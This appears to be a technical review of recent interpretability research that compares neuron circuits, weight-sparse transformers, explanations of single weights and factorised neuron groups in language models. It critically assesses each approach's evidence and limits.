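Transcoders, VPD and ASPD all describe a network in units that researchers have to train first. These units usually introduce reconstruction errors and can change from one training run to the next. The model's own neurons and weights have neither problem. The objection to using them is that one function can be spread across many neurons, each of which can also have many other functions.

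Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. (This is Aryaman Arora, who did not work on the study of word senses.) They traced the circuits a model needs for particular tasks and found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features.

### Circuits made of neurons

The main task is subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama-3.1-8B should give "have" a higher probability than "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" it should do the reverse. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 such pairs to rank units by importance. They kept the highest-ranked units, froze all others at their average activations, and tested the modified model on 40 new pairs.

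They measured the correct verb form's score minus the wrong form's score. Suppose this difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit frozen, and 3.8 with only the circuit running. The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.8/4, or 0.95. In the reverse test, they froze the circuit and left everything else running, which should bring the difference close to 0.

Earlier comparisons with SAE features used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output in place of neurons, and each coordinate is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

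A likely reason is that each neuron applies its own nonlinearity, so replacing two neurons with mixtures of them would change what the layer computes. The coordinates of the residual stream have no nonlinearity of their own, so they can be rotated along with the weights without changing the computation. Suppose a neuron has the read vector (3, 4) and the input is (1, 2), so their dot product is 11. Rotating both vectors can turn them into (5, 0) and (2.2, 0.4), and the dot product is still 11. The neuron is the same, but it now has one non-zero weight instead of two. In a model like Llama, rotating the whole residual stream and every weight vector with it would leave all the predictions unchanged, once the constants used in normalisation are multiplied into the weights.

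Arora and colleagues also changed the measure of importance. The standard measure, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and averages the gradient of the verb difference along the way. In these experiments it needed ten backward passes through the model. Their alternative, RelP, needs one. It treats the attention patterns, the divisor in each normalisation and the logistic factor inside Swish as constants for the sentence in question. A neuron's importance is then

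importance = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

where a and a′ are its activations on the two sentences and m is the verb difference.

Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two dot products. The made-up neuron from the first section has a gate dot product of 3, a logistic factor of 0.953 and a read dot product of 2, so its activation is 0.953 × 3 × 2 = 5.72. Multiplying each dot product by its gradient attributes 5.72 to the gate vector and another 5.72 to the read vector. Together these are twice the activation, so RelP halves both.

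With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and the method counts each one separately at every token position. Circuits of features from public SAEs were about the same size, even though they could include the SAE's uninterpretable reconstruction error as a unit.

The paper's title is broader than this evidence. The comparison with SAEs covers only subject-verb agreement, and in two Gemma-2 models the neurons came close to SAE features without clearly matching them.

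The researchers also traced harder tasks, though without comparing circuit sizes. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", RelP selected 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama. The researchers picked out 23 whose existing labels fitted a step in the reasoning and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

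### What a neuron circuit leaves unexplained

These results identify neurons that matter, but they don't explain the neurons' weights. The paired sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so the test can't detect anything else a neuron does. A sparse circuit of two hundred neurons could therefore consist entirely of polysemantic ones. For example, a neuron that responds to plural subjects, HTTP requests and Korean text would enter the circuit because of the plural subjects, and the test would miss its other two responses.

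The neurons' labels don't fill this gap. They come from an earlier project in which a language model described the text that activates each neuron. Arora and colleagues show how much such labels can miss by tracing how a model adds numbers below 100. For each possible last digit of the sum, they found at least one neuron whose importance depends on whether the sum ends in that digit. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by other numbers up to 9. They found almost none, except for 2 and 5, which divide 10.

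One neuron in layer 21 matters almost only when the sum ends in 1. Its importance is higher on a random problem of this kind than on a random other problem 99.9% of the time. Its label describes the word "and" in lists.

Another neuron matters when the sum ends in 7 and is labeled with years in text about US presidents. The label's two examples, 2017 and 1797, also end in 7, so a description of what the neuron writes might cover both uses instead of only the one in the label.

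The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They measured the strength of each connection on particular sentences, so the list doesn't describe the fixed weights. A circuit is more useful for deciding which neurons' weights are worth explaining than for explaining them.

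### Models trained to have few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers to predict Python code, making their connections sparse from the start. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

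A neuron that reads only a few coordinates of the residual stream can't easily detect a concept spread over hundreds of them, so training neurons to read few coordinates makes single coordinates more likely to have a meaning. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, since the model would work equally well if the residual stream were rotated and the weights adjusted to match.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the task loss at a fixed level. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. Freezing only a circuit's units severely damaged performance on its task.

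The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer is positive on either kind of opening quote. Another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing quote. The two neurons and the parts of the head involved have 41 connections in total, most of which play no part in this task. Some of the circuit's units also respond to other things in ordinary code.

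A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average, causing the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as equally capable dense ones. They don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. Wider models with the same number of non-zero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

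### Explaining one weight at a time

The string-closing circuit explains what a few weights do on one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask whether a single weight can have an explanation that holds across all of the model's training data.

The researchers set a weight to zero, run text through the model, and measure how much the prediction changes at each token. A language model then reads the places that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side, and writes a short Python function that should return "true" wherever the weight matters. They generate 100 such functions for each weight and keep the one with the highest score.

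The score depends on how much of the damage disappears when the weight is restored only where the function is true:

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L_0) / (L_∅ − L_0)

Here L_0 is the loss of the intact model, L_∅ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored where the function is true. The inverse is the recovery computed with the weight restored only where the function is *false*. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. It must be at least 0.75, and the function may be true on at most half of all tokens.

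For example, removing one weight in the sparse code model raises the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only on the words "import" and "from" removes all of this increase, and restoring it everywhere else removes none.

The inverse provides little information beyond recovery. If a weight's effects at different tokens simply add up, recovery and inverse must sum to 1. In the paper's examples they nearly do, with pairs such as 0.79 and 0.19, or 0.34 and 0.65. The limit on how often the function is true is therefore the only real protection against vague explanations. That limit is loose, since a function that is true on 45% of tokens passes if those tokens account for 75% of the effect.

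The table shows the percentage of non-zero MLP weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new text samples was reliably high enough. The two story models have the same architecture, and Pythia-70M is an ordinary pretrained model.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
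| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The last column is the best guide. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 conference abstract on the same comparison, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, the figures for one new sample. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. Its conclusion that most parameters in the sparse models have an explanation depends on counting the zeros, which make up about 99% of the code model's weights.

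The percentages also shift by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the sparse models did better with all four that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried. Single weights in a dense model are at a disadvantage partly because few of them have a measurable effect, but the sparse models also did better when the researchers compared weights with effects of similar size. Another possible reason is that a dense model's individual weights may not be meaningful, since rotation changes them without changing the model's behaviour.

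In the sparse story model, the method can explain a neuron weight by weight. One neuron looks like a detector of speech verbs, with positive inputs on words like "whispered" and negative ones on "is" and "are". It has 86 non-zero read weights. The researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects, and the other 66 had effects too small to measure. Of the 20, six raise the neuron's input on speech verbs, three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The label "speech verbs" leaves out most of this. Some of the explanations are weak. For example, the one for a weight that lowers the input on "would" and "could" recovers only 27% of the weight's effect.

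Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that even a function that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes in those cases. The functions can also use only nearby tokens. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98. Allowing functions to use up to eight earlier tokens as well raised the score to 0.83. Weights that depend on meaning or on distant text would still count as unexplained.

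### Groups of neurons that are active together

In a dense model, a group of neurons may be a better unit than a single neuron or a single weight. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find such groups by factorising a layer's activations. Let A be a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per token. They approximate it as

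A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group, with a number for every neuron, and Y contains how strongly each group is active on each token. Groups can only be added, because the entries of Y can't be negative, but the entries of Z can be negative because neurons' activations can be. The fitting alternates between Z and Y, and keeps only the largest 1% of the entries in each column of Z. In Gemma-2-2B, this leaves about 92 of a layer's 9,216 neurons in each group.

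The neurons' write vectors then show what a group adds to the residual stream:

f = Σ_j z_j w_out,j

The outputs of neurons in a group can partly cancel, as with the write vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the ASPD example, so the group can have a clear meaning even if none of its write vectors does.

To compare groups with SAE features, Shafran and colleagues strengthened one feature at a time, trying seven strengths and both signs, while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model graded how well each continuation expressed the feature's concept and how fluent it was, and the researchers combined the two grades into a score from 0 to 2. At each feature's best setting, groups scored higher than public SAE features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples of the concept. In a separate test of how well features detect their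 concepts in text, groups and public SAE features did about equally well.

But the absolute steering scores were low. In Llama-3.1-8B, the groups' average ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23.

The comparison also has no ideal baseline. The researchers fitted 100 groups per layer to 200 generated sentences about 20 chosen concepts, while the public SAE features were a random sample from much larger dictionaries and may represent concepts that are harder to express. They also trained SAEs with 100 features on the same 200 sentences, and these did worse than the groups. But SAEs normally learn from millions of activations, and the researchers report that training on so few was unstable. They haven't tested the factorisation with thousands of groups.

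Groups can share neurons, which helps explain why one neuron serves several concepts. In GPT-2 Large, strengthening the neurons common to all seven weekday groups raised every weekday's score by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening the neurons found only in the Thursday group raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and changed the scores for the other days by between −1.7 and +0.6.

Each neuron's row of Z lists the groups it belongs to, with a sign and a strength for each. The row briefly describes when the neuron is active and which others are active with it. It doesn't split the neuron's weights, because every group uses the neuron's whole write vector and the factorisation ignores the read and gate vectors.

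### What each approach assumes

| Unit | Assumption about the model | Works on an existing dense model? | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a circuit | A task depends on few neurons | Yes | The neurons' weights and their other uses |
| Groups of neurons | Neurons that are active together serve one concept | Yes | How each neuron's weights divide between groups |
| Single weights | Single coordinates of the residual stream have a meaning | Hardly ever | What the weight computes where it matters |

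Of the approaches that work on existing models, only ROTATE splits each neuron's weight vectors into parts, and it has to assume that those parts align with the vocabulary.

Gao and colleagues tried to bring the advantages of sparse weights to a dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed a coordinate that stores the type of quotation mark. They then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

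The researchers point out that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the coordinates of the sparse model. Explaining a dense model this way still requires learning a dictionary from activations, as well as training the sparse model.
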